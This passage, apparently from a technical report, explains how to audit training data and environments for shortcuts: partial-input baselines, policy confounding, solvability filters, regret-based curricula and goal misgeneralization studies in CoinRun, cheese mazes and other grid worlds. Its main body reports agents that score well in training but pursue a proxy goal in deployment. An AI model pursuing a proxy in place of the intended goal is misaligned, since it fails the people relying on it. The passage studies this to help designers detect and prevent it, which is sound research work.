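A dataset can contain a shortcut even when a model that reads only part of each input scores poorly. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrated this by encoding each label in a pair of code words, one in the premise and one in the hypothesis. There were nine pairs, three for each label, and no single code word favoured any label. A model that read both sentences could get every answer right by looking up the pair, but one that read only a single sentence could not beat chance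 using the code words. Each code word alone provides 0 bits of information about the label, while the pair provides 1.58 bits, the full entropy of three equally common labels.

Feng and colleagues then looked for a similar pattern in the real SNLI data. A model that read only the hypothesis was right 70.10% of the time, compared with 88.28% for one that read both sentences. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised the hypothesis-only model's accuracy to 74.6%. The gain equals 15% of that model's original errors, which are examples that other researchers would have classed as "hard".

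In one example, the noun "camera" helped the model classify "The young boy is crying" as contradicting the premise. The training data contained several examples of people smiling at cameras. Feng and colleagues call this an artefact because a human reader learns nothing useful from the noun alone, though one could also call it weak common sense.

### Agents that cannot see

The same test works for agents. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that could see only the scoreboard and timer in the video game Sonic the Hedgehog. It was trained on 47 levels, with rewards for moving to the right, and still reached the training target of 5,000 reward. The display changes as the character advances, so it can indicate the character's position. A designer listing features of Sonic levels would probably think of slopes and enemies before the timer.

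*Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (Anand, Belilovsky and colleagues, 2018) tests a task in which an agent starts somewhere in a simulated house and is supposed to answer a question such as "What color is the car?" by finding the car and looking at it. The paper compares published agents with simple methods that use only the question. The main one averages numerical representations of the words and passes the result to a linear classifier. *Revisiting EmbodiedQA* (2019) lists this method's accuracy as 50.34%.

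The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two agents, PACMAN and NMC, by how many steps from the target they start. Both were tested after reinforcement learning.

| Method | 10 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 17.15 | 17.15 | 17.15 |
| Nearest training question | 48.45 | 48.45 | 48.45 |
| Word average, question only | 50.34 | 50.34 | 50.34 |
| PACMAN | 50.21 | 42.26 | 40.76 |
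| NMC | 53.58 | 46.21 | 44.32 |

The word-average method beat both agents except when NMC started close to the target. Anand and colleagues found two causes. All but 6 of the 933 test questions also appeared in training, and many questions had one answer that was much more common than the others. The dataset's designers had already removed the questions with the most predictable answers, but enough bias remained for the blind methods to exploit.

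Anand and colleagues conclude that the agents were not using what they saw effectively. *Revisiting EmbodiedQA* objects that the blind method doesn't navigate, while the agents moved towards distant targets, which makes their answers more credible. However, it also shows a case in which PACMAN answered correctly while far from the object. The dataset therefore rewards guessing, but the comparison cannot show how many of the agents' correct answers were guesses.

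More recent tests on robots give similar results. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trained robot policies on recorded demonstrations with the written instructions removed. On 24 tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, these policies succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for policies that received the instructions. On another benchmark, LIBERO, the result depended on whether the scene revealed the task:

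| LIBERO set | Without instructions | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

In the first three sets, each scene goes with one task, so a robot that sees the scene doesn't need the instruction. In Goal, the same bowls, stove and drawer appear in several tasks. Lian and colleagues explain the difference with the same limit that gives a constant feature a score of 0. If the instruction never varies for a given scene, it adds no information about the action, so the demonstrations cannot teach the robot to use it. A designer can fix this by giving each scene several tasks.

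The blind policies' success does not prove Lian and colleagues' further claim that standard models often ignore language. They trained on all four LIBERO sets together, and the policy with instructions scored 97.4% on Goal, so it must have used the instructions there. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) says that a successful partial-input baseline shows that a cue exists, "not that models use it". To test whether a model uses a cue, that paper changes only the cue in an example and checks whether the answer changes.

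The simplest partial-input test gives a policy no input at all. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) runs this test in a driving simulator, using a policy that gives the same command at every step. This constant policy earned 20.2% more reward than a scripted controller and crashed a twelfth as often. The scripted controller is a weak baseline, since it crashed in 37.5% of runs. Even so, the result shows that a high score in this simulator is poor evidence that a model is using visual input, and three of the models tested simply slowed down.

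### Erasing the coin

An auditor of CoinRun could erase the coin from every recorded frame and train a network to predict the reward from the rest. In the unmodified game, the network would probably do well, because the wall at the end of the level shows where the coin was. The auditor would learn that something else in the frames predicts the reward, even without having thought of the wall.

The network's errors put limits on the mutual information. Let $X$ be the picture without the coin. For each row, the network gives a probability to what actually happened, and its log loss is minus the base-2 logarithm of that probability. Let $L$ be the average log loss on new levels. Apart from sampling error, no predictor can have an average loss below $H(R\mid X)$, so

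$$I(X;R)\ge H(R)-L.$$

In the CoinRun logs described earlier, the reward on each step has an entropy of 0.141 bits. If the network's average loss is 0.02 bits, the pictures without the coin contain at least 0.121 bits of information about the reward. Touching the coin determines the reward, so knowing whether the agent touched it can add at most 0.02 bits. If the loss is 0.141 bits, the lower limit is 0, and the auditor has learned little because a better network might still predict the reward from the pictures.

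*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to questions about images and videos. With the images and videos hidden, it trains a language model on four fifths of the questions and scores it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every fifth has been scored. It too describes the score as a lower bound on what a stronger model could exploit.

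Brown and colleagues compare this score with the same model's score before training. Training added 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 on CV-Bench, two benchmarks that generate questions from templates. It added nothing on MMMU, which tests specialist knowledge, although GPT-4o scored 52.3% on MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the images. Brown and colleagues attribute that score mostly to GPT-4o's prior knowledge, not to patterns in the test. An auditor who starts with a pretrained network should also compare its scores before and after training.

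When dividing game logs, the auditor has to keep all the steps of a level in the same part. If the agent will train on a fixed set of levels, the auditor should divide that set instead of generating new levels.

A network can also predict the reward from the player's path after the auditor has erased the coin, because a player who sees the coin walks towards it. To avoid this false alarm, the auditor can train a new agent that never sees coins and compare its return with an ordinary agent's. In stock CoinRun, the new agent could earn nearly the full reward by running to the end, but it would miss many coins if they were placed at random.

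Like the single-feature scores, a learned predictor needs varied data, and more data of the same kind may not add variation. *PerturBot* (2026) reports that additional robot demonstrations can raise the success rate without removing shortcuts. Its remedy includes altering the view from the robot's wrist camera and adding random and failed movements to the training data.

### Finding a name for the feature

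*Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of tests for language datasets, notes that a predictor's good score does not show which feature it used. The designer needs to know the feature to change the generator, and can look for it in several ways.

Brown and colleagues also use a random forest, a predictor that combines many decision trees and scores each input by how much it contributes. For questions about the size of an object, the average size of its category had an importance of 0.968 out of 1. Dishwashers, for example, are all about the same size, so a designer can remove the dishwasher questions or find more varied objects. But a random forest of this kind uses only features that someone has already listed, so it helps more with finding combinations of those features than with finding unlisted ones.

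A saliency map shows which parts of a picture most affect a network's output, for example by blurring one patch at a time. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* used saliency maps to identify the timer in Sonic, along with background objects that move as the character advances. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) tested the method on a known fault. It trained one set of networks with extra pixels at the top of the screen that revealed an expert's next move, and another set with random pixels there instead. The maps clearly distinguished the two sets in all three games tested.

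A saliency map shows which parts of an input affect a network's output, but not how the network uses them. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) trained networks to predict reward from Atari frames and small grid worlds. Its saliency maps showed which changes to the environment would affect the predictions, but not whether an agent following those predictions would still behave correctly after the change.

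More recent work tries to build the list of features automatically using a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that learns to describe another network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues for using this method to find concepts that nobody had thought to look for. Three works from 2026 apply it to records of behaviour or to scored answers:

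- *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) extracts 2,048 features from a robot policy's activity in 500 attempts and looks for those associated with success or failure.
- *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) compares 1,000 high-reward answers from a language model with 1,000 low-reward ones, using 16,384 features.
- *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs a separate language model over the logs of agents in training and uses about 262,000 of its features as tags. It usually correlates them with the training step, to see how behaviour changes, but an auditor could use the return instead.

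These methods can find features that an auditor would not have listed, but multiple testing is again a problem because about 13,100 of 262,000 irrelevant features would pass the 5% threshold by chance. Testing the features one at a time would also miss the relation between the key and the door unless the network already had a feature for "on different sides". The features have no names, so someone has to look at the examples that activate each one and guess what those examples share. The auditor can check the guess by generating levels in which only that feature changes.

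## Which correlations arise from training rather than from the generator?

Features that a generator draws independently can still become correlated in the training log. This can happen as the agent's policy settles, because the agent then follows fewer routes through the levels, and features that coincide on those routes begin to predict each other. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding. The program that chooses the training levels can also introduce correlations, for example by discarding unsolvable levels.

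### The Frozen T-Maze

Suau and colleagues demonstrate policy confounding in a small maze with a green goal and a purple goal at the right-hand end. The agent observes a green or purple signal only at the start. It receives +1 for reaching the goal of the same colour and −1 for reaching the other. Each step adds a reward of −0.1, which favours short routes. The agent always observes its own location but not the signal, so its network receives a stack of recent observations as a memory.

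A trained agent can solve the task without remembering the signal. Suppose it moves up as soon as it sees green, moves down as soon as it sees purple, and then takes the shortest path to the matching goal. After the first move, its location shows which signal it received, so it can forget the signal and still earn +1 every time.

To test for this habit, Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slip from the upper path to the lower one, or the reverse. An agent in the ordinary maze could make the same detour by moving down or up twice, so the route is unusual but the task is familiar. An agent that remembered the signal could still reach the right goal, but the trained agents no longer could. They plot the drop in return, averaged over 10 runs. Under the maze's rules, an agent guided only by its location would end at the wrong goal after each slip and receive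 −1 instead of +1.

Suau and colleagues also looked at when the agents stopped using the signal. They switched the signal in the network's input from green to purple, left everything else the same, and measured how much the action probabilities changed. Before training, the switch had almost no effect. After 10,000 steps, it had a strong effect in the upper right of the maze, near the goals. This effect was weaker after 30,000 steps and had disappeared by 100,000, when the signal mattered only at the start.

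The formal definition compares what the agent experiences with what would happen if someone intervened. Let $\Phi(h_t)$ be the part of the history $h_t$ that the agent keeps, and let $R^\pi$ be the reward under policy $\pi$. The policy confounds this representation if, for some history and action $a_t$,

$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(h_t),a_t)\neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(h_t)),a_t),$$

or if the same difference appears in the probabilities of what happens next. The "do" means that someone sets the retained part to a given value, and the rest of the history can be anything consistent with it, including histories the policy never produces. In the T-Maze, an agent that keeps only its location always finds that the green goal pays +1. If someone placed it at the green goal regardless of the signal, the goal would pay either +1 or −1.

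A confounded agent may also rely on information that would be irrelevant under other policies. If it always starts in the same place and takes the same route, it can tell where it is from the elapsed time alone. Suau and colleagues use this to explain why agents playing Sonic could rely on the game's timer.

### From 0 bits to 1 bit

We can calculate how this correlation grows. Let $S$ be the signal, $B$ the branch the agent takes (green or purple), and $R$ the terminal reward, leaving out the cost of the steps. Suppose the two signals are equally common and the agent takes the correct branch with probability *q*, whichever signal it sees. Then

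$$I(S;B)=1-h(q),\qquad I(S;R\mid B)=h(q),$$

with $h$ as defined earlier. The two quantities always add up to 1 bit.

| Chance of the correct branch | Failures in 1,000 episodes | Signal and branch share | Signal adds about reward, given the branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 75% | 250 | 0.189 bits | 0.811 bits |
| 90% | 100 | 0.531 bits | 0.469 bits |
| 99% | 10 | 0.919 bits | 0.081 bits |
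| 100% | 0 | 1 bit | 0 bits |

When the agent picks a branch at random, an auditor can see from the log that the signal matters, although it predicts the reward only in combination with the branch, like the key and the door earlier. As the agent improves, it produces fewer of the failures that reveal this dependence. Under the optimal policy, the terminal reward is always +1, so an audit that compares features with reward finds no correlation.

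Keeping only the successful episodes from a random player's log causes the same problem. An episode succeeds only if the branch matches the signal, so among the successes the branch and the signal have 1 bit of mutual information and the reward is constant. An auditor should therefore keep the failed episodes too.

Auditing only the generated levels would miss this confound, no matter how many were audited, because the generator sets the signal but the branch doesn't exist until an agent takes it.

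### Other mazes and other training methods

Suau and colleagues tested two more mazes. In Key2Door, the agent collects a key near the left end of a corridor and opens a door at the right end. The observations don't show whether it has the key. In training it always starts at the left, so it always has the key by the time it nears the door. In the test it starts near the door without the key. An audit of the levels could give a warning, because the starting position never varies in training and so would appear in the list of constants.

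In Diversion, the agent crosses a grid of 7 columns and 2 rows. It sees both its column and its row, so it doesn't need memory. The best route stays in the top row, and the agent learns to ignore its row. The test maze has a diversion sign that forces the agent into the bottom row.

In all three mazes, test performance depended on how the agent was trained. PPO learns only from episodes played with the current policy. In the test mazes, PPO agents' return rose, then fell as they committed to one route. DQN also learns from past experience stored in a replay buffer. With a buffer of 100,000 steps, it kept performing optimally in the test mazes long after it had found the best policy.

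With a buffer of only 10,000 steps, DQN's test performance fell too. In these experiments, the share of random moves declined to zero over the first 20,000 steps. By step 30,000, the small buffer had replaced all the experience from that period, whereas the large one would keep some of it until step 120,000. Test performance might also fall with the large buffer if training ran longer.

More random behaviour helped in some mazes. In the Frozen T-Maze, DQN with the small buffer did well in the test if 10% of its moves stayed random, and PPO did well if random actions replaced 20% of the agent's choices in training. These changes also helped in Diversion but did not solve the problem in Key2Door.

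### The advantage function

*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025), a follow-up by the first of these authors, examines one part of the training algorithm in policy-gradient methods. These methods adjust the probability of each action the agent tried according to a weight. The weight can be the action's Q-value, which is the expected return after taking that action in that situation. More often it is the advantage, which is the Q-value minus the average return expected from that situation. The two weights give the same update when it is calculated exactly, but an algorithm has to estimate the update from a limited batch of experience.

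Suppose an agent in Key2Door attends only to its location and cannot tell whether it has the key. The average return that it expects at a location then mixes both cases. Suau shows that the advantage of action $a$ in state $s$ can be written as

$$A(s,a)=\bigl(1-P(s,a\mid\Phi(s))\bigr)\bigl(Q(s,a)-\tilde Q\bigr).$$

Here $P(s,a\mid\Phi(s))$ is how often this state-action pair occurs among all pairs whose states look the same to the agent, and $\tilde Q$ is the average Q-value of the other pairs. The more common a pair is, the smaller its advantage.

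Suau calculates the effect for an agent next to the door. If the agent has the key, moving right opens the door and earns +1. Otherwise, it earns nothing. The Q-values of moving right are therefore 1 and 0 under every policy, but the advantages change as the agent improves.

| Chance of the best move | Visits without the key | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
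|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.8% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 60% | 6.9% | 0.118 | −0.882 |
| 70% | 1.8% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 80% | 0.3% | 0.015 | −0.985 |
| 90% | under 0.1% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

An algorithm that uses Q-values keeps reinforcing "move right here" at full strength every time the agent arrives with the key. A rare mistake without the key has a weight of 0, so it doesn't correct the habit. If the algorithm uses advantages instead, the routine success soon has almost no weight, and in the last row the mistake has more than 150 times the weight of the success.

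The second column may also explain why random actions did not help in Key2Door. With two possible moves, an agent that acts randomly 20% of the time still makes the best move 90% of the time. It almost never reaches the door without the key, so it has almost no such cases to learn from.

Suau trained agents in versions of the same three mazes with a smaller penalty of 0.01 per step, using PPO and the simpler REINFORCE algorithm, with 10 runs each. Agents trained on advantages did well in both the training and the test mazes, while those trained on Q-values did poorly in the tests. In the T-Maze, the agents trained on Q-values ended up always taking the top path for green and the bottom path for purple. Those trained on advantages kept varying their routes and responded to the signal throughout the maze. The signal would therefore correlate less with the agent's location midway through the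 maze in their logs.

This seems to conflict with the 2023 results, where PPO failed although it uses advantages by default. Suau suspected a common extra step that rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which undoes the weighting. PPO agents failed the tests when trained with this step and did well when trained without it. Larger batches helped agents trained on Q-values in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in the T-Maze.

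Unscaled advantages made the problem much smaller, but this was shown only in three tiny mazes built to expose it. Suau draws no conclusions about complex environments and says that using advantages does not guarantee a causal representation. The mathematical result also assumes that the algorithm estimates Q-values at least partly from actual returns. It does not hold in its present form if a network that cannot tell two situations apart estimates the Q-values instead.

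### Auditing several stages and several policies

Since policy confounding appears during training, an auditor should compare logs from several stages with the generated levels. If two features are independent in an early log but strongly dependent in a late one, and the levels come from the same distribution, the agent's behaviour is a likely cause. If the dependence disappears when a different policy plays the same levels, the first policy caused it.

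The second policy must reach the unusual situations. Given the percentages for Key2Door, and treating visits as independent, an agent that moves at random must visit the door 17 times for the auditor to have a 95% chance of seeing it there without the key. An agent that makes the best move 80% of the time must visit about 1,000 times. If the simulator allows it, starting the agent next to the door without the key takes far less computation.

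Using several logs also requires more statistical testing. Five saved copies of the agent, each playing with and without extra random moves, produce ten logs, so testing every pair from a list of 200 features takes 199,000 tests instead of the 19,900 needed for one log. Under the Bonferroni correction, each test also needs ten times as many shuffles, so the calculation takes about a hundred times as long. An auditor can shorten it by testing only pairs that combine a generator parameter with something the agent does, or by testing in full only the pairs whose scores change most between logs.

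Extra exploration also has drawbacks. Suau and colleagues note that it may be unacceptable where safety matters, and that too much noise changes which policy is best. *Explore-Go* (2024) adds a period of pure exploration at the start of every training episode. In its illustrative task, this kept the agent from relying on a correlation between the background colour and the best action. The results on Procgen were mixed, and the main agent does not learn from the exploratory steps, so they can be wasted. A later paper on the method, *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024), includes those steps in the total training steps, which makes comparisons with ordinary training fairer.

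### Filters that connect independent parameters

Designers often filter out unsolvable levels because they waste training time. Suppose a generator makes each maze small or large with equal probability, and independently places the goal near the start or far from it with equal probability. An agent can finish within the time limit unless the maze is large and the goal is far away, so a filter removes the levels that have both features.

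| Maze | Goal | Levels generated | Levels after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Near | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Small | Far | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Large | Near | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Large | Far | 2,500 | 0 |

Before the filter, maze size and the goal's distance from the start have 0 bits of mutual information. Afterwards, they have a correlation of −0.5 and 0.252 bits of mutual information. In every large maze that remains, the goal is near the start. An agent could learn to search only near the start of large mazes, and then fail in a large maze with a far goal and a longer time limit.

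As with the cube's colour and position in Lift, a ranking by reward would not show this, so the auditor has to compare the two parameters across the levels that passed the filter. It also helps to record the rejected levels, because they show which combination is missing. The designer can then give large mazes more time instead of discarding them.

The filter's weaknesses can add further correlations. Some filters have a program play each level and reject those it cannot finish. If that program cannot backtrack, like the one Withington and Tokarchuk used to play Super Mario, every accepted level can be solved without turning back. The agent gets no evidence that turning back is ever necessary.

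### Adaptive curricula

An adaptive curriculum changes the mix of levels during training according to how the agent performs. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) studied a curriculum that favours levels with high regret, where the agent earns much less than the best possible return. This can help against goal misgeneralization, because an agent that pursues a proxy goal incurs regret in levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. But the curriculum also avoids unsolvable levels, where regret is zero, so it acts as a solvability filter even if the designer did not add one.

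A curriculum can also strengthen the correlation that a filter creates. Suppose the agent's regret is 0.1 in small mazes with a near goal, 0.3 in small mazes with a far goal, 0.3 in large mazes with a near goal, and 0 in large mazes with a far goal, which are unsolvable. If the curriculum chooses levels in proportion to regret, maze size and goal distance have a correlation of −0.75 and 0.522 bits of mutual information, about twice as many bits as after the filter alone.

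Jiang and colleagues studied how a curriculum changes the distribution of parameters, not correlations between pairs of them. They call this change curriculum-induced covariate shift, a form of sample-selection bias. If the agent can work out a parameter's value from what it has seen, the shift does not change the best policy, as long as the curriculum still includes every value that occurs in use. Otherwise the agent has to rely on how common each value is, and it can learn the wrong frequencies from the curriculum.

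One task has up to eight rooms, with an apple and a banana in the last. Only one fruit gives a reward in each level, and the agent cannot see which. The apple is correct in 70% of levels and gives a reward of 3, while the banana gives 10 when it is correct. Always choosing the apple earns 2.1 on average, and always choosing the banana earns 3.0. If a curriculum raised the share of apple levels above 77% (10/13), the apple would become the better choice in training.

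In the experiment, the share of apple levels varied widely, and the agent still did not consistently choose the banana after 200 million steps. When Jiang and colleagues fixed the share at 70% and let the curriculum control only the rooms, the agent learned to solve longer levels and to choose the banana.

In the second task, a car races on tracks with patches of ice that it cannot see. The curriculum included less ice than ordinary random sampling did, even though ice is difficult, probably because tracks without ice offer higher returns and so leave more room for regret. On tracks with a realistic amount of ice, the agent trained with this curriculum had an average return of 543 (standard error 21), compared with 581 (standard error 23) for random sampling, a difference that could be due to chance. The corrected method, SAMPLR, achieved 616 (standard error 6), a much clearer difference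 from the curriculum's result.

SAMPLR lets the curriculum choose where ice appears, but calculates each update as if the ice the agent has not yet seen followed its real distribution. Jiang and colleagues did this with a second simulator, which they reset at every step to match the first. The method requires a simulator that can be reset to an exact state, and knowledge of how common ice will be where the agent is deployed.

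An auditor of a curriculum should log the levels the agent trained on, weight each by how often the agent played it, and measure correlations separately for each period of training. Suppose half the mazes are large and half the goals are far away throughout training, but the correlation between size and distance is −0.5 in the first half and +0.5 in the second. The correlation over the whole log is then 0, although the agent trained on correlated levels the entire time.

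## How well does a measured correlation predict the goal an agent learns?

A feature's correlation with reward is, by itself, a poor predictor of the goal an agent will pursue. Researchers have tested this by varying how often a proxy goal fails in training, then checking which goal agents pursue in levels where the proxy and the intended goal conflict. Agents that saw the proxy fail at the same rate sometimes learned different goals.

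### Moving a few coins

In the worked example, moving 2% of the coins lowers the correlation between the end of the level and reward only to 0.98. The example left open whether this would change what an agent learned. Langosco and colleagues studied almost exactly this case. They trained a series of CoinRun agents, changing only the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin, and tested them all on levels with randomly placed coins.

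When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents ran past it to the end of the level much less often. Larger shares helped further. Langosco and colleagues did not test shares between zero and 2%, and they claim only that 2% greatly improves the result, although Abdel Sadek and colleagues later described it as enough to prevent goal misgeneralization in CoinRun.

### Moving the cheese a little

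Langosco and colleagues got a different result in a maze where a mouse agent is rewarded for reaching cheese. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the agent learned to go to that corner and ignored cheese placed elsewhere. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, varying its size from 1 to 16. As the region grew, the agents did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

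Exceptions to "the cheese is in the corner" were very common in these mazes. If a region's size is the length of its side, and walls are ignored, a region of size 4 has 16 cells, so the cheese is outside the exact corner in 94% of mazes. In CoinRun, exceptions in 2% of levels made a large difference.

The likely reason is that these exceptions barely reduce the agent's reward. A mouse that runs towards the corner and looks for cheese only when it gets close will still find the cheese in every training maze, perhaps after a few extra steps. With a discount factor of 0.999, ten extra steps reduce the reward by about 1%, whereas a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin loses the whole reward.

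The measured correlation also depends on how precisely the auditor defines the feature. If the cheese is always near the corner but often not exactly in it, "cheese in the exact corner" would look like a weak confound, even though the agent can exploit "cheese near the corner." An auditor should therefore measure positions at several scales.

### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran a more systematic test in three games. In each, a mouse moves around a 13 × 13 grid in which every cell has a 25% chance of being a wall. For each game they wrote two generators, one for levels that rarely or never separate the proxy goal from the intended goal, and one for distinguishing levels, which usually do.

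| Game | Source of reward | Proxy goal | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reaching the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reaching the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish placed independently |
| Keys and Chests | Opening chests | Collect keys as well as chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

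The training distributions mixed the two kinds of level, with distinguishing levels making up between 0.001% and 10%. For comparison, other agents trained on no distinguishing levels or only on distinguishing levels. Under ordinary training, the agent received new levels from the same mixture throughout. Training lasted 200 million time steps, or 400 million for Keys and Chests, and each test used 256 distinguishing levels.

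In Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, ordinary training produced agents that pursued the proxy goal when distinguishing levels made up less than about 10% of the training mixture. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough to prevent this. The agents that failed were still competent. They scored well on ordinary levels, and they reached the corner or the dish when the cheese was elsewhere.

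These percentages represent many levels. The training program ran 256 copies of the game at a time, for 128 steps per batch. If each copy started one new level per batch, an agent saw about 1.56 million levels in 200 million steps. If 1% of those were distinguishing levels, it saw about 15,600 of them. An auditor with a log of these levels would quickly notice that the cheese was often away from the corner, yet the agent trained on them still learned to go to the corner.

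### Why rare exceptions leave room for a proxy goal

Theorem 1 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues explains how this can happen. With rewards scaled so that every return is between 0 and 1, let *α* be the share of distinguishing levels in training and *β* the larger share in deployment. Let *C* be the minimum loss from the earlier definition of a *C*-distinguishing level. Training rarely finds a perfect policy, so let *ε* be the most that the trained policy's average return may fall below the best possible.

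The theorem says that if *α* ≤ *ε*, at least one policy meets all of these conditions:

- Its average return in training is within *ε* of the best possible.
- In deployment, it pursues the proxy goal as well as any policy could.
- In deployment, its return for the intended goal is more than *βC* below the best possible.

The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy goal in every level. In non-distinguishing levels, this policy loses nothing. In distinguishing levels, it can lose at most 1, the whole range of returns. Its average return over the training distribution $\Lambda$ is therefore

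$$V^{R}(\tilde\pi;\Lambda)\ge \max_{\pi}V^{R}(\pi;\Lambda)-\alpha\ge \max_{\pi}V^{R}(\pi;\Lambda)-\varepsilon.$$

For example, if 1% of training levels are distinguishing, a proxy-seeking policy loses at most 0.01 in average return. If training may stop anywhere within 0.02 of the best return, it may stop at this policy. But if every deployment level is distinguishing and pursuing the proxy forfeits more than half the available reward, the same policy loses more than 0.5.

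The theorem shows that a proxy-seeking policy is possible, but not that training will find it. Many other policies, including the best one for the intended goal, are also within *ε* of the best return. Which of them an agent learns depends on the biases of the network and the training algorithm, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out of the theorem.

An *α* greater than *ε* does not guarantee safety either. If a policy loses an average of *ℓ* in each distinguishing level, its loss over all the training levels is *αℓ*, so it stays within the tolerance whenever

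$$\alpha\ell\le\varepsilon.$$

This fits the mazes with cheese near the corner. Almost every one of those mazes can be an exception, but if each exception reduces the reward by only 1%, the total loss is also about 1%. In CoinRun, an agent that misses the coin gets no reward, so exceptions in 2% of levels can reduce its total reward by up to 2%.

The product *αℓ* is more informative for an auditor than the correlation, because it is the training reward the agent loses by following the proxy. The auditor can estimate it by programming one player to pursue the suspected proxy and another to pursue the intended goal, then comparing their returns. However, the auditor does not know *ε*, which can depend on the algorithm, the network and the length of training.

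Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the effect of longer training in Cheese on a Dish. When 0.1% of the levels were distinguishing, ordinary agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish as training continued past 200 million steps, as we would expect if longer training reduces *ε*. At lower shares, agents still pursued the dish even after 1.5 billion steps.

### Why no single correlation is safe

If an auditor of either cheese game records one row per open cell and compares the position of the cheese with the position the proxy goal favours, the correlation is very close to 1 − *α* with this many cells. That is about 0.99 when 1% of levels are distinguishing and 0.90 when 10% are.

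At a correlation of 0.99, ordinary training generally led to the intended goal in Cheese on a Dish but to the proxy goal in Cheese in the Corner. No correlation threshold could classify both correctly, because their correlations are nearly the same. An auditor who required a correlation of 0.90 or lower would reject mixtures that work in Cheese on a Dish. They would also reject the CoinRun mixture with 2% of coins moved, which helped a lot.

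The way observations are encoded can affect which goal an agent learns, even when the game and the levels stay the same. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent observes a stack of yes-or-no grids, with one grid each for the walls, the mouse and the cheese, but six identical grids for the dish. Abdel Sadek and colleagues added the extra copies to make the agent more likely to learn the proxy goal.

A further experiment varied the number of dish grids in the agent's observation. With one grid, ordinary training was fairly resistant to goal misgeneralization, even when distinguishing levels were rare. Adding copies of the grid made agents much more likely to pursue the dish. An audit of the levels would have found the same correlation in every version, because the copies change only how the agent sees the dish. The detectability score used in medical imaging would probably not help either, since a network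 can read the dish's position perfectly from one grid or from six.

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour a proxy over the intended goal when the proxy is simpler for the network to learn or gives more frequent feedback. They suggest that more frequent feedback led their Keys and Chests agent to favour keys, since it met keys more often than it could open chests.

### Partly learned goals and changing evidence

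A threshold between safe and unsafe generators also assumes that an agent learns either the proxy or the intended goal. The agents that Shah and colleagues trained on 25-step episodes of Monster Gridworld learned something in between. As described earlier, they preferred shields, but less strongly than an agent that always chose shields over apples. Apples earned a reward during training and shields never did, but this evidence against the proxy did not fully correct the agents.

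The evidence can also change as an agent learns. In Tree Gridworld, another environment from Shah and colleagues, an agent earns reward by chopping down trees. New trees grow more slowly when few are left, so the best policy is to spare trees when they are scarce. The agent learns continuously and the environment never resets.

At first, the agent was so bad at chopping trees that chopping faster always increased its reward, so its experience was consistent with the goal of chopping as fast as possible. Once it became skilled, it destroyed all the trees in most copies of the environment and earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave trees standing when there were few. An auditor would have found chopping speed perfectly confounded with reward in the early log but many exceptions in the later one, although the rules of the environment had not changed.

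### Which of two tied features an agent follows

Brown and Young trained 298 agents in small mazes to study how agents choose between tied features. Each agent learned to reach one object, or two different objects in successive stages of training. Some training mazes also contained a second object that gave no reward.

Each agent completed 100 test episodes with every one of the 276 possible pairs from a set of 24 objects. The set included a colour and two shapes that no agent had trained to reach. The result of each episode was the object the agent reached first, or neither if it reached no object within 200 steps.

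Brown and Young compared features using the 108 agents trained without a second object. The general preference for shape over colour depended on the particular shape and colour. An agent trained to reach a red cross strongly preferred crosses to other red objects. An agent trained to reach a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

Crosses had the strongest influence of any feature and black had the weakest. Black may have been a less useful guide because the maze walls were also black. The agents in the yellow-line maze, by contrast, usually followed colour.

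### Goals left over from earlier training

The agents trained in two stages still valued features of their first goal after the second stage, even when the second goal lacked them. If both goals shared a feature, the agent valued it more strongly and learned less about the second goal's new feature than it would have without the shared one. Reversing the order of two such goals could significantly change the agent's preferences.

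Suppose a designer trains an agent to reach a red cross in one set of mazes and then a red ring in another. Red predicts the reward in both stages, so the agent may rely on red and learn less about rings. An auditor who checked only the second set would find that red and ring predicted the reward equally well, but could not tell that the agent already favoured red. The audit should therefore cover every stage of training.

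### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from the objects it trained on. The model assigns each object a value, the sum of a value for its colour and one for its shape. The higher an object's value, the more likely the agent is to choose it. Simulated training raises the goal's value and changes the values of other objects according to how similar they are to the goal.

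If all values start at zero and the simulation runs until they stop changing, training on object *g* gives another object *o* the value

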